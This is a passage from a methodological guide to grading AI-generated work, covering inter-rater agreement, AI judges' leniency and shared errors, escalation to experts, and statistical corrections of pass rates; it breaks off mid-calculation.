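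Kappa is undefined if both graders pass everything, because chance agreement is then 100%. Its value also depends on the mix of good and bad work, so a kappa from a batch of mostly sound proofs isn't comparable with one from an evenly mixed batch. It is also imprecise in small samples. For the 100 outputs above, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.6. A report should therefore give the four counts in the table as well as kappa.

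Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes no sense for a point scale such as the olympiad's 0 to 7, where a 6 against a 7 is trivial and a 0 against a 7 is alarming. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the graders) / (average gap expected by chance).

Weighted kappa, unlike ordinary kappa, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Suppose two graders mark 100 outputs 0, ½ or 1. They agree on 70, giving 0 to 20 outputs, ½ to 30 and 1 to 20, and differ on the other 30, equally often in each direction. If 28 of the differences are half a point, spread evenly over the scale, and two are a whole point, ordinary kappa is 0.54 and weighted kappa is 0.60. If all 30 are a whole point, ordinary kappa is almost the same, at 0.55, but weighted kappa is only 0.34. Some versions of weighted kappa square the differences,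 which penalises large ones even more, so the report should name the version used. For three or more graders, an evaluator can average kappa over all pairs or use a related statistic, such as Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

How much agreement is enough depends on the purpose, so it helps to set a minimum before seeing the results. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) did this for experts checking whether AI answers to medical questions contained particular claims. It required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 for one kind of label and 0.667 for another, but the experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49. Agreement varied by subject, from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims.

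### What disagreement does to a score

Disagreement between experts distorts every score that depends on their verdicts. GDPval's 71% gives an idea of how much. To keep the sum simple, ignore ties and suppose that one output in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, which gives *q* ≈ 0.82.

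If an expert grader picks the better work 82% of the time, an AI system whose work was truly better on every task would win only 82% of its comparisons. A system whose work was better on 80% of tasks would win 69%. The experts' mistakes pull every score towards 50% and make the gaps between systems look smaller than they are. Taking the majority verdict of three graders would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 82% to 91%, if their mistakes are independent.

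The same limit applies to an AI judge when an evaluator scores it against one expert at a time. Even a flawless judge would match a single expert only 82% of the time. By the same calculation, GDPval's automated grader, which agrees with experts 66% of the time, would pick the better output about 74% of the time.

An AI judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In the Redpine study, kappa averaged 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between an expert and the better of two AI judges. If everyone's mistakes were independent, this would make the judge more accurate than a typical expert. But experts can share a mistaken habit, and a judge with the same habit will agree with them more often without being more accurate. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* therefore treats the result as agreement with a noisy panel and does not claim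 that the judge is better.

When graders give marks or pass-or-fail verdicts, the evaluator needs a human baseline, the score that the same graders give known good human work under the same conditions. The baseline can be far below 100%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found one of 68% in a study of code, so an AI system that passed 60% of the time would be 8 points behind good human work, not 40. PaperBench instead compares AI systems with people who attempted the same tasks and who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three attempts averaged 41% after 48 hours of work, so 50% on those papers would be an excellent score.

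### From first draft to final marks

A scheme needs a pilot before anyone relies on it. Two or three experts independently grade perhaps 20 outputs of varied quality, then compare their marks criterion by criterion. Twenty outputs are too few to estimate kappa precisely, but they will usually expose a criterion that people read differently. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), for example, five graders judged whether 30 outputs kept to the intended scope. One grader marked a single output as below target, and another marked 13.

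The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If one grader overlooked something, the scheme may be fine. If the graders read a criterion differently, the evaluator should rewrite it and add a borderline example with the correct mark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends taking such examples from cases where the experts initially disagreed. Breaking a vague judgement into yes-or-no questions can also help. When *RubricsTree* (2026) did this for AI-written health advice, kappa between its AI judge and experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79.

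Sometimes the experts understand the criterion in the same way but want different things, as the maintainers who helped with DoGBench did. Some cared most about style, and another about where information belongs. One wanted every page to be complete in itself, while another preferred to introduce details gradually. Liu and colleagues considered all of these views defensible. The evaluator then has to choose a priority and state it, or report separate scores.

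Each maintainer's scheme covered only one documentation task and took 30 to 60 minutes to write. With one maintainer per project, that person's tastes would also have influenced the scores. Liu and colleagues therefore had AI models draft the schemes and compared some of the drafts with schemes that maintainers had approved. The drafts covered 91% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, but the maintainers' schemes covered only 60% of the drafted criteria, partly because experts often leave routine checks unwritten. Experts often agreed with the extra criteria when they later saw them. Agreeing with a criterion is easier than thinking of it, so an expert's approval of a finished scheme is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

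After rewriting the scheme, the graders should try it on fresh outputs, since agreement on the old ones may only show that they remember the discussion. Each grader then trains on a few outputs with settled marks. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts without such examples scored 75 AI tools for medical research, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average. They put only 28 of the tools in the same category.

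During the main grading, a second expert should grade a random share of the outputs without seeing the first expert's marks. Neither expert should know which outputs have two readers. Suppose 40 of 200 proofs get a second reading and the graders disagree on eight. The observed disagreement rate is 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 36%. At 20%, a second grader would have given a different verdict on about 32 of the 160 proofs that had only one reader.

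A third expert can settle disagreements by checking whether each reported error is real, which is much easier than finding it. When errors are hard to find, this works better than a majority vote. If each reader independently has a 40% chance of finding an error, at least one of two readers will find it 64% of the time, but at least two of three will find it only 35% of the time, which is worse than relying on one reader. Graders have to write down where each error is so that the adjudicator can check it. The adjudicator should see their reasons but not their names.

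The evaluator should calculate agreement from the marks given before adjudication. In one of Liu and colleagues' checks, an AI judge matched the human marks on 310 of 330 criteria (94%). One of the paper's authors had resolved disputed human marks after the review, and Liu and colleagues warn that the figure isn't equivalent to blind agreement between two people.

Finally, the evaluator can mix in unlabelled work of known quality. Known good work provides the human baseline and shows how often graders produce false fails, but someone has to check it first, as the approved documentation with the unreadable password shows. Known faulty work shows how often graders produce false passes, though a handful of examples gives only a rough estimate. Graders who catch all ten planted faulty outputs could still be missing up to 26% of such faults. Giving the same grader a few outputs twice, some weeks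 apart if possible, also helps catch the kind of drift that Schipper found.

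## Using AI models as graders

At the rates used above, one expert reading of a proof costs $75. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid about 16 cents per olympiad proof for grading by Claude Opus 4.7, and less than 0.2 cents for grading by a smaller open model. At those prices an evaluator can grade every output several times, so the main concern is how often the grades are wrong and whether they are too high or too low.

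### Building an AI judge

An AI judge consists of a model, a prompt and a small program that reads the model's reply. The prompt always contains the task and the output being graded. It can also include a marking scheme, a reference solution, or documents that the output relies on, such as the court filings behind a case summary.

Giving AI graders reference material usually helps, though not always by much. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct proofs to make 48 flawed solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad, then had AI judges grade them with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Having both raised the judges' agreement with the experts (weighted kappa) by 0.06 on average. No judge scored above 0.53 without them or reached 0.70 with them, while two experts reached 0.76 with each other. A few small models did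 worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution. The benefit is more consistent when judges check claims against a document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving the judge the document helped on all eleven benchmarks.

The evaluator then decides whether the model marks the whole output at once or each criterion separately, and how the program will read the verdict. Grayzel's judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 6 or more counted as a pass. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, made their judges return a bare score and asked for the reasons afterwards. A program can read a bare score easily, but the reasons may only justify a decision already made. Asking for the critique first doesn't fully solve this. When Gonzalez and colleagues let judges write one, the judges often described a serious flaw and passed the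 proof anyway. The evaluator can instead have the judge list each error and say whether it is fatal, and have the program fail any output with a fatal error.

Running the judge more than once makes its verdicts steadier. In Ospanov and colleagues' test, taking the most common mark from 16 runs improved agreement with experts by about 5% over a single run. Votes from different models can also make the grading stricter or more forgiving. Grayzel had three cheap models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs, of which human graders had passed 34%. The published figures imply these error rates:

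| Rule for passing a proof | Faulty proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three judges pass it | 16% | 9% |
| All three judges pass it | 7% | 22% |

Even under the stricter rule, about one in seven of the proofs that passed was faulty.

In another design, Ospanov and colleagues had the model defend each possible mark from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each defence was, with more runs for the most promising marks. Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa was 0.63 with this method, up from 0.46 with a majority vote using one of the standard prompts. DeepSeek V4 Flash's was 0.66 with both.

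AI judges are most reliable on the easiest grading tasks. The mathematics platform MathArena uses one to compare a model's final answer with the known answer. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that this judge was right on 99.65% of past responses. Their BrokenArXiv test prompts models to prove statements known to be false. The judge only has to recognise whether the response claims a proof, because any proof of a false statement must be wrong. Neither task shows whether a model can write a good proof, but the verdicts need little expert checking.

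### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested whether more elaborate judges are worth building. The study, from the policy research organisation RAND, used four sets of work that experts had already marked: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about laboratory biology, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. Error is the average gap between the judge's mark and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. These are the results for GPT-4.1, the strongest judge on most of the sets:

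| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric: mark everything in one call | 13% | 10% | 12% | 4% |
| Metaprompting: an AI model first rewrites the marking scheme | 13% | 44% | 13% | 13% |
| List of items: one yes-or-no call per item | not tested | not tested | 14% | 9% |
| Criteria decomposition: an AI model splits the scheme into weighted criteria | 14% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
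| DSPy: software tunes the prompt on invented examples | 20% | 47% | 12% | 19% |

RAND's headline figure, 9 to 25 percentage points, is how much the single rubric reduced the error compared with weaker judges using the same method. On the harmful requests, for example, the error fell from 35% with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, to 10% with GPT-4.1.

The elaborate methods probably did badly for different reasons. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted the prompt too closely to the invented examples, and that rewriting a marking scheme can add noise. On the biology answers, the list of items did help smaller models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26% to 16%. Breaking up a scheme can also work for other material, as it did for the health advice in *RubricsTree*. The single rubric is still the sensible design to try first, because it is the cheapest and a more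 complicated design is only worth using if it performs better.

Yes-or-no questions don't remove the need for interpretation either. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) used them to grade engineering coursework and sorted the disagreements between AI and human graders by cause. Nearly half were differences of interpretation, such as whether a student had answered a question implicitly. The AI had overlooked or misread something in 23% of the disagreements, and the human grader was wrong in 7.5%.

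RAND also compared the single-rubric judge with people who weren't experts. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays, which took about five hours and cost $300 per person. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in 10 seconds for 19 cents. Three research assistants each graded the 48 biology answers in about four hours for $240, compared with 16 seconds and 16 cents for the model. After RAND adjusted for differences between graders, the model's error was 3 points lower than the assistants' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers.

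The biology difference could be chance, and RAND calculated that the essay trial was too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably. The pilot is better evidence about cost than about accuracy, and it offers little evidence about replacing experts, because their marks were the standard for both groups. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so newer judges may behave differently.

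### QEDBench: AI judges against mathematicians

QEDBench measures how well AI judges grade work that requires expertise. Gonzalez and colleagues collected 272 proof problems at the level of an advanced undergraduate or a new graduate student, and five AI models attempted each one. The 48 human graders had doctorates in mathematics or theoretical computer science, were studying for them or had taken doctoral courses. They spent over 1,000 hours on more than 1,300 proofs. Two graders marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Their instructions were to give full credit for valid proofs that differed from the reference. Marks ran from 0 to 1, and 0.9 or more was a pass.

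Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them, while the most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%. Gonzalez and colleagues also report how often judges accepted faulty proofs, which makes it possible to work out what happens to 100 typical proofs, about 68 of them sound:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Faulty proofs among them | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
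| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 13 | 8 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because many of its false passes and false fails cancelled out. A similar pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge agrees with experts about individual proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro made the fewest errors of these three judges but still accepted 38% of the faulty proofs. Some of those proofs had only one small, isolated mistake, which earned them a score of 0.75 and counted as a fail.

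The judges' errors varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama's average mark was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 marked 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 marked 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts let standard steps in complex analysis go unstated, while the models required them.

Part of the gap in combinatorics may come from the proofs, because a lenient judge raises scores most where many proofs are faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 100% of the differential equations problems but only 27% of the combinatorics problems. A judge that accepted every sound proof and three quarters of the faulty ones would report 100% and 82%, shrinking the difference between the two subjects from 73 points to 18.

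Changing the judges' instructions had little effect. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without proof, but its correlation with the experts' marks fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts hadn't used that scheme, so the correlation would probably have fallen further if the model had enforced it. Asking the judges for a plain pass or fail didn't remove the leniency either.

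### Are newer judges less lenient?

Grayzel's results suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pass faulty proofs less than half as often as GPT-5.2 Pro did in QEDBench, at least when they have a reference solution. On a sample of 200 olympiad proofs, the published scores imply that Opus 4.7 passed 25 of the 143 faulty ones, or 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 26. But the proofs were different from QEDBench's, and a reference solution makes judging easier, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the models.

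AI graders still struggle with subtle errors. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in solutions. Given a reference solution and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro scored these solutions about 1.4 points too high out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 points too high and Kimi K2.5 2.2 points too high, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored them about 0.6 points too low. Newer judges can therefore be too lenient or too strict, so an evaluator can't assume that one will be strict.

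Training can reduce a judge's tendency to score too high. After Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on AI-generated proofs with planted errors, its average excess on similar proofs fell from 1.5 points to 0.8. An evaluator who can't train a judge can require a unanimous vote, or use a sample of expert grades to correct the judge's scores statistically.

### Polish and family ties

Some AI judges give higher marks to proofs that look more mathematical. Gonzalez and colleagues measured the density of symbols and formatting commands in each proof. Density correlated with marks from Qwen 2.5 Max (0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16), but not with those from GPT-5.2 Pro. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in marks, which is too little to explain most of Llama's leniency but could still favour a system that writes in a dense style. An evaluator can test for this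 bias by having the judge grade plain and elaborate versions of the same proofs, and can test for a preference for length by padding the proofs with harmless text.

A judge that works well on human writing may also do worse on AI writing. In *BenGER* (2026), which tested answers to German legal questions, the AI judge's marks for reaching the right result correlated with humans' marks at 0.76 on human-written answers and 0.62 on AI-written ones. Evaluators therefore need to test a judge on the kind of output it will grade.

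Judges can also favour their own outputs or those of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that every judge favoured its own outputs to some degree. In nine of twelve pairings of Qwen models, the judge also favoured the related model's outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study by Pombal and colleagues that found bias towards related models even in rubric-based grading.

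Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may rate its own work highly when the work is good, or when the problem is so hard that the model makes the same mistake in solving and grading it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared each judge with others of similar ability. On one set of mathematics problems, this removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference, but on a broad multiple-choice test, most of the 11 models still showed a significant preference. In QEDBench, after adjusting for the quality of the proofs, the largest preference for a judge's own model family was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

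The way to protect a ranking from favouritism is to use a judge from a company whose models aren't being tested, or to repeat the grading with judges from several companies, as LexRubric did. Neither method corrects mistakes that models from every company make.

### Faults in the middle and faults of omission

A judge may miss faults more easily in longer outputs. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on financial documents with errors in different places. The models found errors most easily near the end, less easily near the beginning, and least easily in the middle. The tested models included small ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so these differences may be smaller for today's leading models.

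An evaluator can divide a long contract into overlapping sections and have the judge check each one. This puts every clause near the beginning or end of some prompt, but the judge could miss a contradiction between clauses on pages 4 and 31. Catching that would require a further check that compares definitions, amounts and dates across the whole contract. To test whether these steps help, the evaluator can plant the same fault at different points and compare how often the judge finds it.

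Omissions are even harder to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of AI-written medical notes have the same weakness in detecting omissions. On real notes, a judge given a revised prompt found more omissions than an ordinary judge and raised half as many false alarms, once the researchers reset the threshold for reporting an omission. Telling the judge what the work should contain is probably the best general remedy. For a supply contract, the prompt could list the required clauses and ask the judge to quote each one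 or report it missing.

The medical study also shows that planted errors can make a judge look better than it is. On errors of wrong information, the judge scored 0.94 when the researchers had planted the errors, but 0.83 on a set that physicians had curated.

### When judges make the same mistakes

If nine judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would remove most of them. But AI models learn from much the same text, and they tend to fail on the same outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

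effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If the correlation stayed at 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

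Running one model more times helps even less with shared mistakes, because it mainly smooths out random variation. Voting can also make the result worse. On Grayzel's sample of 200 proofs, the majority vote of three cheap judges agreed with humans slightly less often than the best single judge did, and cost about five times as much.

Panels are more useful for finding faults than for voting on them. Litvak's best single system caught 71 planted errors, but all the systems together caught 93, because each found some that the others missed. The pooled list will also contain every system's false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. Someone, usually an expert for specialist work, then has to check each suspected fault.

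### Using AI to help a human grader

An AI model can point out suspected errors and leave the verdict to the expert. This uses expert time well if experts can check a named error much more easily than they can find it. Nie and colleagues found that this was true of an AI model. But the grading model has to name the right error. An expert who is told only that a 40-page proof is "flawed" still has to read it, and one who is given the wrong explanation may waste an hour on a sound lemma.

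*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models could tell if a solution was flawed and whether they could identify the error. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Experts checked long solutions and recorded where the flawed ones went wrong. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions, but worse at saying what was wrong with them.

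The table shows how often the best model and the human experts identified the error that the annotators had recorded:

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Explanations of surgery questions | 82% | 85% |
| Explanations in Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

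The 34% comes from a single clinician, so it doesn't show that models are better than doctors in general. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may have favoured some ways of writing. The last row is the most worrying for graders, because a correct conclusion seems to hide faulty reasoning from both people and models. A reference solution may help here too. On the science questions, the best model named the first error in 69% of flawed solutions, while a model that also had the correct solution agreed with the annotators 79% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may find more errors.

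Experts have found some useful criticisms in AI reviews of journal papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer noticed a physiologically impossible heart rate, and another was the only reviewer to question a contradiction about how a device was sealed. But one expert complained that an AI reviewer had missed the real problem with a paper's claim about efficiency. These examples don't show how much time an AI grader saves.

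*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured how an AI assistant that cited the documents affected reviewers' accuracy and speed. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers have to check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the time per requirement fell by 26%, from roughly 49 seconds to 37. The time saved wasn't statistically significant for two of the requirements, including the chain of ownership of the debt. The task suits an assistant because reviewers can go straight from a citation to the evidence, whereas a gap in a proof may take much longer to confirm.

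Human reviewers don't catch every mistake an AI judge makes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's findings about teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong findings and rejected 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 20 of an AI judge's 100 findings were wrong, experts would remove about nine of the wrong findings and eight of the correct ones, and 13% of the findings they kept would still be wrong. In the study, experts also often doubted a wrong finding without changing their own mark.

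False alarms can use up the time the AI was supposed to save. If a model lists eight suspected faults in a proof and each takes five minutes to check, the grader spends 40 minutes on the list, nearly as long as the 45-minute reading in the earlier budget. The evaluator can limit this by making the model quote the exact step it flags and explain the suspected error, and by showing graders only the suspected faults that would change the verdict.

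Graders may also stop looking for faults once they have worked through the AI's comments. To guard against this, they can read the output and record a verdict before they see the comments, although this gives up most of the time saved. A less time-consuming precaution is to withhold the comments on a random share of outputs and include some outputs with known faults in both groups. The evaluator can then compare how long graders took and how many faults they missed with and without the comments.

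## Combining a few expert grades with many automated ones

An evaluator might have 1,000 AI-written proofs and enough money for 150 expert readings. An AI judge can grade all 1,000 cheaply but will get an unknown number wrong. The evaluator can use the expert readings to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the overall pass rate, and also to catch faulty proofs before anyone relies on them. Correcting the pass rate requires a random sample, while catching faulty proofs requires choosing those most likely to be faulty or to do the most damage if they are.

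### Dividing the expert budget

A reasonable split is 100 readings for a random sample, 30 for proofs where an error seems likely or would have serious consequences, and 20 for proofs on which AI judges disagree. The 30 might include proofs in a field where the judge has done badly before, as several judges did in combinatorics, or results that a client plans to build on.

The evaluator has to keep the 50 hand-picked readings out of the judge's error rate. If the judge is wrong on 10% of all proofs but on 40% of the hand-picked ones, the experts will find about ten mistakes in the random sample of 100 and 20 in the hand-picked 50. Pooling them gives an error rate of 20%, twice the true figure. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), a study of whether AI models playing professionals admit to being AI, the judge's predictions partly determined which responses people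 checked, so the paper warns that its error rates don't describe responses in general. Weighting can correct this if the evaluator recorded each output's chance of selection. An output with a one-in-ten chance then counts as ten outputs, and one with a one-in-two chance as two.

A random sample gives a more precise answer if the evaluator first sorts the proofs into bands by the judge's score and samples from each band. The table compares two ways to share out 100 readings:

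| Judge's score | Proofs | True pass rate | Readings in proportion | Readings concentrated on doubtful proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 90% | 60 | 20 |
| Middle | 300 | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| Low | 100 | 10% | 10 | 20 |

The true pass rate for the whole pile is 70%. In both plans, the evaluator estimates it by weighting each band's result by the number of proofs in the band. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. With 100 readings and no bands, it is 4.6 percentage points. Sampling each band in proportion to its size lowers it to 3.7 points, which would take about 152 readings without bands. The concentrated plan gives 4.5 points, because only 20 readings represent the 600 proofs in the top band.

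In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested such plans on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems with human verdicts. They recommend starting with proportional sampling. Once they had sorted outputs into ten bands, using the judge's scores again to correct the estimate reduced the average squared error by only 1% to 5%. Unequal sampling sometimes helped more, but it made estimates worse where the judge was confident and the human verdicts varied.

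*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of output where the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly. That makes sense if the evaluator knows which types those are, but finding out uses part of the budget. When Liu and colleagues used a first round of human labels to adjust the sampling, estimates improved for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight tests on preferences. The usual 95% intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

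### Escalation and the errors it misses

*Escalation* means sending an output to an expert only when cheaper graders disagree or are unsure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turned this into a method with a guarantee. Its judges chose the better of two AI outputs and gave a confidence level. A judge's verdict counted only if its confidence was above a threshold. Otherwise the comparison went to a stronger model, and it stayed undecided if that model was also unsure.

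They set the thresholds using 500 comparisons that people had already judged. Starting from a very strict threshold, they lowered it as long as they could be 90% sure that the judge disagreed with people less often than a chosen limit. To get a realistic estimate of the judge's confidence, they prompted the model to imitate five different human annotators and averaged the results.

On pairs of summaries, the method met its target of 90% agreement in 91% of 1,000 trials and decided 56% of the comparisons. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value decided 90% of the comparisons but met the target in only 42% of trials. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may decide more.

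A simpler version needs fewer human grades. If the evaluator fixes a threshold in advance and experts find no mistakes in 45 randomly chosen verdicts above it, the evaluator can be 90% sure that at most 5% of such verdicts are wrong. If the experts find one mistake, they have to check 77 verdicts in total to support the same claim.

Both versions work because people also check some of the verdicts the judge was confident about. If experts grade only the disputed outputs, they never see the errors that all the judges share. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) shows how many errors that can leave. Three small models judged short factual claims, some with altered numbers, and their majority vote accepted 42.7% of the false ones. Rechecking the disputed claims against a trusted source lowered this to 20.1%. All three judges had accepted the remaining false claims, so rechecking disputed claims could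 not catch them.

Rechecking every claim that the majority had accepted removed all the false passes and took only slightly more checks, 454 compared with 420. But this policy accepted only 58% of the true claims, compared with 76% when only disagreements were rechecked, because true claims that the majority had rejected stayed rejected. Larger models shared errors too. In a panel of three larger models, all three accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

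In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas those of independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. If judges agree on 800 of 1,000 proofs and are right about 90.9% of those, about 73 undetected errors will remain after experts settle the other 200.

The remedy is to have experts also check a random sample of the verdicts on which the automated judges agree. If they check 50 agreed passes and find no errors, the true error rate could still be up to 6%. Better measures of risk may help to choose extra outputs for checking. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) presents a measure that, on five benchmarks, was better than the alternatives at identifying wrong verdicts that at least 80% of judges had supported.

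### Correcting the pass rate for known errors

Two error rates determine how far a judge's pass rate is from the true share of sound outputs. *Sensitivity* is the share of sound outputs that the judge passes, so a sensitivity of 95% means a false-fail rate of 5%. *Specificity* is the share of faulty outputs that the judge fails, so a specificity of 80% means a false-pass rate of 20%.

The outputs that a judge passes are a mixture of sound ones it rightly passed and faulty ones it wrongly passed. If *t* is the true pass rate,

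observed pass rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with *t* gives

observed + specificity − 1 = *t* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and therefore

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the observed pass rate is 70%, the sensitivity 95% and the specificity 80%, the true rate is 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 667 would then be sound. The judge would pass about 633 of those and 67 of the 333 faulty ones, for a total of 700, which matches the observed rate. If the specificity is only 60%, the same observed rate means a true rate of 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5%.

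Without the correction, the first judge would also shrink the gap between any two systems to three quarters of its true size. It would overstate pass rates below 80% and understate those above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for this crossover point, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

Correcting an automated grader's pass rate for its grading errors involves dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which also magnifies chance errors. Llama 4 Maverick's results in QEDBench imply a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 25%, so the divisor is about 0.22. A chance error of one percentage point in the pass rate from its grades would move the corrected estimate by about 4.5 points.

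The two error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of expert grades. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error, which, apart from small adjustments, is

√[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *spec*(1 − *spec*)/*f* + *t*² × *sens*(1 − *sens*)/*s* ] / (*sens* + *spec* − 1).

Here *o* is the observed pass rate on *n* outputs, and the experts have graded *s* sound outputs and *f* faulty ones. With 1,000 judge verdicts and 100 expert grades, the standard error in the first example is 4.3 points, slightly lower than the 4.7 points from the expert grades alone. With a specificity of 60%, the standard error rises to 7.2 points, compared with 5.0 from the expert grades alone, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

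Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for the correction to be worthwhile. A judge that is equally good at recognising sound and faulty outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time. Otherwise, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the expert grades alone, however many verdicts the judge gives. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

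Sometimes the evaluator knows the error rates only roughly. If the specificity in the example could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, the estimate is a range from 54.5% to 66.7%, before allowing for chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on a judge's error rates into the estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a method that doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Experts grade a random sample of the outputs, the judge grades everything, and the evaluator adds the average difference between them to the judge's score:

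estimate = judge's average on the many outputs + average of (expert − judge) on the few.

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. If the judge is too lenient by eight percentage points on average, the first term will be about eight points too high and the second will be about −8 points, so the bias cancels. This works whether the judge is lenient, strict, or lenient in algebra and strict in geometry, as long as the expert sample has the same mix of problems as the rest.

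For example, a judge passes 70% of 1,000 outputs that no expert has read. On 100 others from the same pile, which experts have graded, it wrongly passes 12 and wrongly fails 4. The expert's grade minus the judge's is −1 for the 12, +1 for the 4 and 0 for the remaining 84, so the average difference is (4 − 12) / 100 = −0.08. The estimated pass rate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62.

The standard error has one part for each average. The differences have a variance of 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536, and the judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so

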